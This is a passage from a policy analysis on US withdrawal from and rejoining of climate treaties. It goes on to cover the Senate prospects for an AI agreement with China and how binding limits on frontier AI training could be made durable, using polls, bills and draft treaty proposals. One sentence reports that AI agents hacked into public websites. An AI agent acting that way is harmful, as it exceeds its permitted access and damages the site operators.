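- **Declaring the exit void.** A president who accepted Koh's argument could announce that Trump's notice had never been valid. Rademaker doubts that this would work abroad, because other governments do not normally examine whether a notice complied with the sender's domestic law.

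DT Vollmer, of the Canadian firm Resilient LLP, thinks rejoining may be extremely difficult without a two-thirds Senate vote, according to SEEC's *US will stand alone outside world’s climate treaty*. But anyone who sued to stop a president from rejoining would face the same obstacles as someone suing to stop a withdrawal. Gerrard told Inside Climate News that if courts treat leaving as a political question, they might treat rejoining as one too. A president is therefore likely to prevail whether leaving or rejoining.

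### The calendar for 2029

Rejoining is simple under international law. A country becomes a member of the UNFCCC 90 days after it deposits its instrument with the UN, and a member of the Paris Agreement 30 days after it deposits a second one. Only UNFCCC members can join Paris, so Nevitt and Patel add the two periods and get 120 days from the inauguration.

Rejoining both treaties could take only 90 days. The Holy See, which had never joined either treaty, deposited its UNFCCC instrument on 6 July 2022 and became a member on 4 October (United Nations' *Accession (with declaration)* (2022)). It deposited its Paris instrument on 4 September, a month before its UNFCCC membership began, according to a companion United Nations record. Both memberships began on the same day. The Holy See (2022) had said it would act as soon as the Paris Agreement's legal requirements allowed. The table applies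 both schedules to a president who acts on 20 January 2029.

| Step | One period after the other | Overlapping periods |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit of UNFCCC instrument | 20 January 2029 | 20 January 2029 |
| Deposit of Paris instrument | 20 April 2029 | 21 March 2029 |
| UNFCCC membership | 20 April 2029 | 20 April 2029 |
| Paris membership | 20 May 2029 | 20 April 2029 |

Both schedules assume that the president relies on the 1992 consent or on presidential power alone. Waiting for a Senate vote or a new law would add months, if either came at all. On the faster schedule, the United States would have been outside the UNFCCC for just under two years and two months, and outside Paris for almost three years and three months.

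### Membership that follows the presidency

An easy exit from a treaty does less damage to other governments when the United States can also return easily. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in January 2026 that the doors "remain open" to the United States. Other governments would have little reason to refuse a large emitter and donor, and the convention's rules do not require them to vote on its return.

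But the new membership would be as easy to end as the last. If the United States rejoined in April 2029, the three-year bar on giving notice would expire in April 2032. A hostile president taking office in January 2033 could give notice that day and leave in January 2034. Other governments could therefore count on less than five years of formal membership. Galbraith concedes that a power to rejoin would let presidents "zig-zag" through treaties, though a rule that allowed only exits would leave the country in fewer treaties.

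The treaty may also change while the United States is out of it. Westrate warns that without American negotiators at the talks, as there were in Paris, the remaining members could adopt a new agreement that even a willing president could not join without Congress.

Rejoining is even less dependable for treaties with few members. A country can rejoin a two-country treaty only if the other country agrees. Even in a larger group, one country's exit can prompt others to leave. Within two months of the American departure from the Open Skies Treaty, Russia announced that it would quit too, which left Biden with much less to rejoin.

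Governments at COP31 had begun to adjust. Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026) described a world learning to "stop waiting for Washington". A country that wants American money or data would be prudent to seek delivery within a single presidency. A president who rejoins in 2029 can restore membership in 90 days, but the United States will still have gone years without paying or reporting.

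## Could an AI agreement win two-thirds of the Senate?

No president has sent the Senate a treaty on AI, so the evidence of how senators would vote comes from letters, bills and public statements, most from the autumn of 2026. Members of both parties have proposed domestic rules for the most advanced models, but calls for an agreement with China have come almost entirely from Democrats. From January 2027, a treaty will need votes from at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat supports it.

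### Four predictions

If the Senate approves only treaties that match policies the country has already adopted, an AI treaty will need a domestic law first. Senators could then accept requirements that American companies already had to meet, such as government testing of models before release. They would reject a treaty that paused AI development unless Congress had already agreed to a pause.

If the terms matter most, a treaty could pass sooner, as long as it bound China as tightly as the United States and did little economic harm. Those were the two conditions of the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Senators would probably also want proof that the United States could catch China cheating, since doubts about detecting small nuclear tests helped defeat the test-ban treaty in 1999.

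The pessimistic view is that once Republican activists and primary voters come to see limits on AI as a Democratic cause, fewer than 11 Republican senators would vote for a treaty, even one with good terms that China had accepted in full.

On the remaining view, presidents can act without the Senate, so senators would never vote. A president who expected to fall short of 67 votes would promise only what existing law allows, as Barack Obama did in Paris. That would be easier for an exchange of safety information than for a pause, which would require legal power to make private companies stop.

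### The September letter and Sanders's treaty

On 23 September 2026, the day before Donald Trump was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping, 17 senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using advanced AI. They wanted it to include human control of autonomous systems and technical means of verification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

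Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the effort, and all the signers belonged to the Democratic caucus. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They cited American–Soviet arms control as evidence that rival powers can agree on ways to check each other's compliance. They wanted Congress to pass safeguards at home without waiting for Beijing.

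The 17 signers were just over a third of the 47 senators then in the caucus. Others may agree with them, but 17 is far fewer than the 65 sponsors from both parties that Byrd–Hagel had in 1997.

Democrats were also pressing Trump to keep American technology from China, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Elizabeth Warren, who had signed the letter, appeared with Schumer that same day at a news conference about the summit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senators can support both an AI agreement and chip restrictions, but China might ask for chips in return for accepting limits, and senators would then have to choose.

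Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, went further and called for a treaty with China, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). His model was the INF Treaty, the nuclear agreement that Ronald Reagan signed with Mikhail Gorbachev and that Trump later left.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed a law banning "superintelligence", which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The department would have to work with the State Department towards international bans.

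Even some supporters of a deal with China did not back Sanders and Casar's ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

### Republicans at home and abroad

Several Republican senators want rules for American AI companies. John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a way to shut down any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that the requirement would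 reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Since a single objection was enough to block the request, the episode doesn't show how many Republicans would have voted for the bill.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they asked congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents hacked into public websites.

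The Republican leader, John Thune, was writing another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By late September, talks between Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, had stopped. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the elections. Klobuchar is now leaving the Senate, so Thune will need a new Democratic partner.

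These bills show that some Republicans will regulate AI, but a senator can support domestic testing and still oppose a treaty. When Republicans talk about AI and China, they usually talk about winning. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In July a senior Republican senator urged the administration to counter the spread of Chinese models among American companies (IANS, *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*, 2026). Democrats share some of this concern. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties supported keeping the American lead at a congressional hearing in June.

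Trump's position on AI regulation has shifted back and forth. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A week later he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In October the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

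Until January 2029, the Senate will probably vote on an AI treaty only if Trump wants it to. If he did, Republican senators would be much freer to support it. If he continues to describe international limits as a globalist scheme, a Republican who votes for them will have to explain the vote to primary voters.

### AI beside ozone and carbon

The table compares AI with the two environmental issues on the matters that influenced senators.

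| | Ozone, 1988 | Carbon dioxide, 1997 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Existing EPA powers and a proposed rule | No limits and no cost estimate | Several bills, no law |
| Companies | Preference for a worldwide limit over American rules alone | Strong resistance from energy and manufacturing firms | Split |
| Limits on China | Yes, after a ten-year delay for developing countries | None | Proposals to bind both countries, but no agreement |
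| Main places with something to lose | Few states with large CFC producers | Coal, oil and manufacturing states | California and Washington state; data centre sites elsewhere |
| Division between the parties | Little; critics mostly wanted a stronger treaty | Wide among senators, narrow among voters | Narrow among voters on safety, wider among politicians on China |

The EPA's power over CFC producers helped persuade them to accept a treaty, but AI companies face no similar federal threat. They do face state laws, which they want Congress to replace with a single federal law. The most comprehensive House bill, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws on AI development for three years. Congress can provide that relief without a treaty, so state laws give AI companies less reason to support an international agreement than the EPA's power gave CFC producers.

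Strict federal rules could change this. Casar said that some people in the technology industry had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international one. CFC producers made much the same argument, but it can also be a way to avoid regulation altogether, since an agreement with China may never come.

The companies disagree. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some companies' leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. On the day Senator Sanders announced his bill, technology chief executives were also urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

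According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), donors to Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that resists AI regulation, include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network argues that regulation helps China and protects the largest companies from competition. The Montreal Protocol faced no organised campaign of this size.

An AI agreement starts from a better position on China than Kyoto did. Kyoto exempted China, but American advocates of an AI agreement want to bind China more than any other country. A deal that set the same limits and dates for the United States and China would meet Byrd–Hagel's developing-country test under almost any interpretation.

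Equal terms may not satisfy senators who want the United States to stay ahead. Such terms would have answered Robert Byrd's complaint about Kyoto, but Johnson objects that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium. A mutual pause would stop the leading country as well as the one trying to catch up, so an American who believes the lead is large and valuable could object even if verification were perfect. Senators who think the lead is small, or that no government can control what either country is building, have more reason to accept a pause.

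Geography is also more favourable to an AI agreement than it was to limits on carbon, which divided Democrats from coal and manufacturing states from the rest of their party. The leading American AI developers are mostly in California, and Microsoft and Amazon are in Washington state. Democrats hold all four Senate seats in those states, and Maria Cantwell of Washington signed the September letter. Data centres are more widespread, but people living near them often dislike them. In November, local voters in ten states voted against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centres, by Gage's count. Those voters were not asking for a treaty, but the results give senators less reason to protect the industry than Byrd had to protect coal.

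### Why AI might stay bipartisan

Voters of both parties put safety first when pollsters ask them to choose. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, broke down the answers by party:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the higher priority in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Innovation is the higher priority | 10% | 18% | 10% |
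| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of it | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about it | 10% | 42% | 36% |

Nearly three-quarters of Republicans chose safety a day or two after Trump had called the danger a hoax. Of these Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of the handling of AI, and more than two-fifths had no opinion on it. A Republican senator therefore risks less by breaking with the president on AI than on most issues.

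Other surveys found similar agreement. In July, majorities in both parties wanted a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*). In a September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Republicans have also grown more open to cooperation with China in general, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

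Activists and donors have not divided by party either. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke at the same AI conference in September. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes this as part of a backlash that crosses party lines. Leading the Future has separate groups to support Democrats and Republicans, whereas oil and coal donors have long favoured Republicans.

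The industry also did poorly in the midterms. Its allies spent $27.9 million, while groups favouring AI safety or populist limits on the industry spent $44.4 million, and all 11 candidates whom the populist groups targeted lost. Because Democrats won by a landslide, it is hard to say how much the spending affected the results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, still expects members of Congress to fear the industry less. Hashim thinks a law requiring tests and government approval for the most powerful models could pass early in 2027, and that Trump might sign it.

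### Signs of a split like the one on climate

Agreement among voters is less reassuring than it seems, because voters of both parties largely agreed about climate in 1997 and moved apart only after their leaders did. The two parties' leaders have begun to give different signals on AI, and the gap in approval of Trump's policy shows how voters could divide if they came to judge AI by who supports it.

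The disagreement is sharpest over whether to slow AI development if it means falling behind other countries, which is the question a treaty would raise. A Politico poll summarised by Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on slowing down, and Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. A mutual pause would avoid that choice if people trusted China to comply, but many would not.

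Polls disagree about whether either party has an advantage on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, Rasmussen Reports found in September that Democrats had a significant one. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Democrats are trying to make AI their issue. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) treats the midterms as a mandate that the party should act on before 2028. The Republican Nathaniel Moran wrote a companion essay, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Moran has sponsored a shutdown bill with a Democrat, so the two parties can still support the same measure while giving their voters different reasons, as they did with the Kigali Amendment.

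*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that opinions varied widely within each party, although Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation. After the elections, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicted that Democrats would fracture because very different kinds of candidate had won. Every Democrat who votes against a treaty raises the number of Republicans it needs. A treaty banning superintelligence could lose moderates who would support a treaty on testing.

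On this evidence, AI has not become a party issue the way climate has, and a domestic testing law could plausibly attract the four Republicans needed to end debate. Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz have all sponsored or negotiated AI bills. A treaty would need seven more votes, and none of those four senators has backed limits negotiated with China in the bills and statements described here. An agreement on testing and verification would have a reasonable chance if it followed a domestic law and the president wanted it. A treaty pausing development would have very little chance in the Senate that meets in January.

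### What to watch in the new Congress

Some votes and statements in 2027 and 2028 would help to show which explanation is right:

- **Republican votes for a domestic AI law.** A bill that got 60 votes, with four Republicans, could become law if Trump signed it but would suggest that a treaty was well short. Eleven or more Republicans voting for mandatory tests or a power to block models would be much better evidence for a treaty than the same number voting for a study.
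- **Cosponsors by party.** A resolution urging talks with China would be a good test if a dozen Republicans sponsored it. A list of conditions like Byrd–Hagel would reveal less, because senators who want no treaty can sponsor that too.
- **Reactions to specific terms.** If Republicans who oppose a draft say what verification or timetable would change their minds, and then support a draft that includes it, the terms matter. If they reject any limit that also binds the United States, the pessimists are probably right.
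- **Company lobbying after a law passes.** AI companies that have to meet American rules may start asking for the same rules abroad, as CFC producers did. If they spend their money on repeal instead, ozone is a poor guide.
- **Republican voters and primaries.** The share of Republicans who put safety first was 73% in September 2026. A steep fall would resemble what happened on climate, as would primary defeats for Republicans who had voted to regulate AI. Kennedy's and Thune's seats are next up for election in 2028.

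## Which legal route would make an AI commitment last

The United States has not joined any binding international agreement that limits AI. It has reached a few political understandings with China and signed one treaty that it has not ratified. The next president could drop the understandings without asking Congress or giving notice.

A binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable models) would take longer to end formally. How long companies obeyed it would depend mostly on whether an American law imposed the same limit, and much less on which legal route the president used to join.

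### What the United States has promised so far

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. The talks that followed were the first American–Chinese dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on AI's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

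The two governments announced the channel in separate statements, and China's was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but the reports mention no signed text for the AI channel. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the channel a consensus the two sides reached during the visit.

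The second understanding concerns weapons. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Reports differ on what this covers. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a promise that AI would not launch major strikes on its own, and notes that neither government has explained how the promise would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that officers write the rules a weapon follows.

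Both understandings, as made public so far, are non-binding. That may not matter much for the incident channel, because each government wants the other's warnings and can stop sharing its own if the other stops. The promise about weapons is harder to rely on, because neither side can see into the other's command systems. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the idea has outlasted one change of president, although Trump did not present his understanding as a continuation of Biden's.

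The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Biden left office without sending it to the Senate, and Trump is not known to have sent it since. Ratifying it would not limit the training of frontier models.

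The United States also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and neither did China. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate".

### Four routes to a limit on training

Most proposals for a binding agreement would limit the computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. To enforce this limit, the government would need the power to inspect data centres, demand reports and stop a private company from training a model. The table compares how the four routes would work for such a limit, based on the Senate that meets in January 2027.

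| Route | Speed of entry | Votes needed | Power over American companies | What a hostile successor must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Under 7 months from signature for the Montreal Protocol; nearly 6 years from adoption for Kigali | 67 senators if all vote, including at least 11 Republicans | Probably none without an implementing law, which also needs the House | Give notice; any law remains |
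| Congressional-executive agreement | 19 months from signature for NAFTA's replacement; faster if Congress authorises it in advance | A House majority and usually 60 senators, including 4 Republicans | The same law can impose the limit | Give notice; the law remains |
| Executive agreement | Under 5 months from signature for Paris | None | Existing laws only | Give notice and revoke any orders |
| Non-binding commitment | One summit | None | Existing laws only | Stop complying |

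A president who wanted to act quickly would prefer one of the last two routes, but existing laws give presidents little power over AI training. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows roughly how far a president can go alone. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

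That order only asked for information. No existing statute clearly lets a president forbid an American company to train a model on its own computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists some laws the government could build on. One requires a licence to share controlled technology with foreign nationals, another allows secrecy orders on patent applications, and a third makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. These laws mostly restrict what people may share, so they would do little to stop a company training a large model in private.

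If a limit covered military systems, a 1961 arms control law might also apply. It bars the government from agreeing to limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as an armament, so a president who relied on an executive agreement would invite a dispute.

The choice for a binding limit is therefore mainly between the first two routes. Nyarko found that Article II treaties have lasted longer on average, though this may be because presidents use them for agreements that would have lasted anyway. A treaty limiting private companies would almost certainly need a law as well, and Congress could use that law to authorise the agreement itself, as it did for the SALT I arms agreement in 1972. Authorising the agreement by law would take seven fewer Republican votes than a treaty.

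Those seven votes would still be useful because they would show other governments that the limit had support in the party that might take power next, but a law that passed with 67 votes would show the same thing. On the evidence so far, a congressional-executive agreement with broad support from both parties looks like the best route, although some senators would object to losing their separate vote on a treaty.

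### What the proposed agreements say about leaving

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit frontier AI. They have written much more about chips and inspections than about how a country would join or leave.

The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than developers used for some widely available models of 2025, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is about how such a limit should end. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let developers train models above a threshold but require them to pause if government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

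| Proposal | Duration | Withdrawal | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Unlimited, with a review every three years | For "extraordinary events", on 12 months' notice | A technical body, subject to veto by a council led by the United States and China |
| Finke, July 2026 | Five years, with an optional two more | For extraordinary events, on 4 months' notice | The members, on conditions proposed by a new organisation |
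| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Government safety institutes |

Finke chose a four-month notice period by imagining that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could leave before the outsider was ready. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier development had joined.

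Scher and colleagues propose making it much harder to leave. During the 12 months' notice, the departing country would have to hand over or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, it could face sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes if it tried to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties.

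The terms might deter a small country from leaving, but they seem unlikely to deter the United States, whose president would presumably be leaving in order to use those chips. Disabling privately owned data centres would require legal authority and probably compensation. The terms would also make it harder for the United States to join, because senators would be voting for a text that authorises other countries to attack American data centres in some circumstances.

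None of the three proposals sets out how the United States would approve the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues argue that the risk is severe enough to justify trying to ratify a treaty, though they report that other researchers consider this infeasible in the short to medium term. Finke analyses what governments would want from an agreement but does not discuss legislatures. The withdrawal and revision articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues do not specify what domestic approval a member needs. Another article requires each country to pass any laws it needs to punish prohibited research, but does not specify whether the country must do so before joining. If a president ratified first and Congress then refused to pass the law, the United States would be in breach from the start.

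The amendment rule would cause trouble in the Senate too. Scher and colleagues would let the council change even the main articles by consensus, without new ratifications. An American president could therefore accept a stricter limit, or agree with China on a looser one, through a representative on the council. Senators would probably ask for an assurance like the one they received on climate targets in 1992.

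### If an opponent takes office in January 2029

Suppose an agreement takes effect for the United States on 1 July 2027. That date is optimistic, since Congress would have to act about as fast as the Senate did on the Montreal Protocol. Suppose also that a new president who opposes the agreement takes office on 20 January 2029 and gives notice of withdrawal on the first day its terms allow.

| Exit terms | Earliest notice | Exit | Membership under the new president |
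|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months' notice (Finke) | 20 January 2029 | 20 May 2029 | 4 months |
| 6 months' notice (START I, Open Skies) | 20 January 2029 | 20 July 2029 | 6 months |
| 12 months' notice (Scher and colleagues) | 20 January 2029 | 20 January 2030 | 1 year |
| 3-year bar, then 1 year's notice (Paris) | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2031 | 2 years and 5 months |
| 4-year bar, then 1 year's notice (Vienna Convention on ozone) | 1 July 2031 | 1 July 2032 | 3 years and 5 months |

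The second and fourth rows differ by nearly two years, entirely because of the withdrawal clause. An executive agreement with the Paris clause would keep the United States in longer than an Article II treaty with six months' notice.

These dates show only how long the legal duty would last. The new president could revoke any executive orders on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's, and tell officials to stop inspecting data centres. Regulations would take longer to remove, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the result in court. Even if a statute remained, the president would decide how actively to enforce it.

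Companies might start preparing before the inauguration. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire will use the remaining time to prepare for larger projects. The election of an opponent in November 2028 would give them the same reason to order chips and plan training runs. A developer that broke ground on 20 January and matched the fastest construction so far would have a new data centre by 20 May. That is two months before an exit on six months' notice would take effect, and more than two years before an exit under the Paris clause would. A developer that already had enough chips could start training at once.

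The president could also weaken the agreement without leaving it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, urgent inspections of suspected sites require consensus on the council, where the United States would have a seat. An American representative could therefore block any urgent inspection of an American site.

China would probably respond well before the formal exit. Unlike a Paris target, a limit on AI training depends on each side holding back because the other does. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American companies resumed large training runs in early 2029, Chinese leaders would have little reason to keep their own companies waiting until 2031.

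### Making the limit harder to abandon

A domestic law passed before the agreement would help most, but its wording would matter. If Congress only allowed an agency to require tests, a hostile president could stop requiring them. Congress could order the agency to test every model above a threshold by a set deadline, and let outsiders sue if it failed. Such a suit put the EPA under a court deadline on CFCs in the 1980s. Courts are much less willing to order an agency to penalise a particular company, so even a well-drafted law would leave the president considerable discretion over enforcement.

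The law would also need to protect the offices that carry out the commitment. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on government AI safety institutes to set thresholds and decide when development must pause. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission, without a vote in Congress. Similar changes could destabilize a treaty that depended on such an office.

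Another proposal is to bring senators into the negotiations early. Senate leaders formed a bipartisan observer group in 1985 to follow arms talks with the Soviet Union, and the Senate easily approved the INF Treaty that came out of those talks, though Reagan's support and the treaty's terms probably mattered more. But while negotiators could still change the terms, observers would at least learn which ones their colleagues would reject. Senators serve for six years, so some observers from 2027 would still be in office in 2029 to defend the agreement they had helped shape, though they could not stop a president from leaving it.

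Judging by the table, a more direct remedy would be a clause that bars parties from giving notice of withdrawal for a long period. Such a clause kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for most of Trump's first term. Congress could also forbid withdrawal by statute, although it is unsettled whether such a law binds a president.

Finke's reasoning, however, counts against a long bar on withdrawal. Governments will hesitate to join an agreement they cannot leave if the risks change, and a member that feels trapped may cheat. A long bar would also be dangerous if China broke the rules or a country outside the agreement caught up. Under treaty law, a serious violation by one party can already entitle the other to suspend its own duties. Negotiators could therefore combine a three-year bar with a right to suspend the limit once inspectors had confirmed a violation. A threat from a non-member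 would need its own clause, because nobody would have broken the agreement.

Scher and colleagues also mention physical barriers to leaving. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or require chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries. These barriers would constrain a hostile president regardless of American law. But Congress would have to give Beijing control over some of America's most valuable equipment, so few senators of either party would be likely to accept them.

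Verification would be easier to defend in the Senate. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so large projects are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues propose combining inspections with satellite images, records of chip sales and protection for whistleblowers, while leaving the United States and China free to use their own intelligence agencies. If a new president expelled the inspectors, China could still watch by satellite. Other governments would therefore learn quickly if American policy changed, although verification would not prevent the change.

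Violations need a penalty, and trade rules could provide one even after the United States had left the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to certify countries only if they enforce common AI standards and restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not. They compare it to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market. An American company that wanted customers in member countries would have a reason to keep testing its models, whatever the president thought of the agreement. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members work in a similar way.

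If the United States left an AI agreement, the other members could keep its rules on testing and reporting incidents, but probably not a cap on training, because they would be holding back while the leading country moved further ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Testing rules are therefore the safer choice for a government that doubts the United States would stay in the agreement.

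### Does AI change too fast for lasting terms?

Some would object that a lasting agreement on AI is a mistake, because nobody can write terms in 2027 that will still make sense in 2031. The numbers give this objection real force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would loosen as follows:

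- By 20 January 2029, almost 19 months after the agreement took effect, developers could do about 5.5 times as much with the permitted computation.
- By 1 July 2031, when an exit under the Paris clause would take effect, they could do 81 times as much.

By then, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as computation because faster algorithmic progress would make the cap obsolete sooner.

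The usual approach is to make the procedures permanent but allow the numbers to be adjusted, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals it already covers. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review the threshold at least once a year and another to review it every couple of months.

In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members had made after the United States joined, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, were not law that American courts could enforce. If an international body lowered the limit on AI training, American companies might therefore have no duty to follow the new limit unless Congress had told an agency to adopt it. Congress could write that instruction into the original law, but some members would resist letting foreign governments help set rules for American companies. A likely compromise is to let the agency decide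 after considering the international recommendation.

The other possible answer is a short agreement, such as one with Finke's five-year term. Governments may accept a stricter limit if they know it will end, as coffee exporters did in 1962. But an agreement that took effect on 1 July 2027 would expire on 1 July 2032, and the president elected in 2028 would decide whether to extend it. A president who disliked the agreement but did not want to be blamed for leaving could let it expire.

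New START, the nuclear treaty with Russia, came close to ending that way. Its term was ten years, and the president could agree to one extension of up to five years without returning to the Senate. Trump left office in January 2021 without extending it, and Biden did so two weeks later, two days before it would have expired. An AI agreement could avoid this risk by staying in force unless its members voted to end it, with regular reviews of its limits. A president who opposed it would then have to give public notice of withdrawal and wait for that to take effect.
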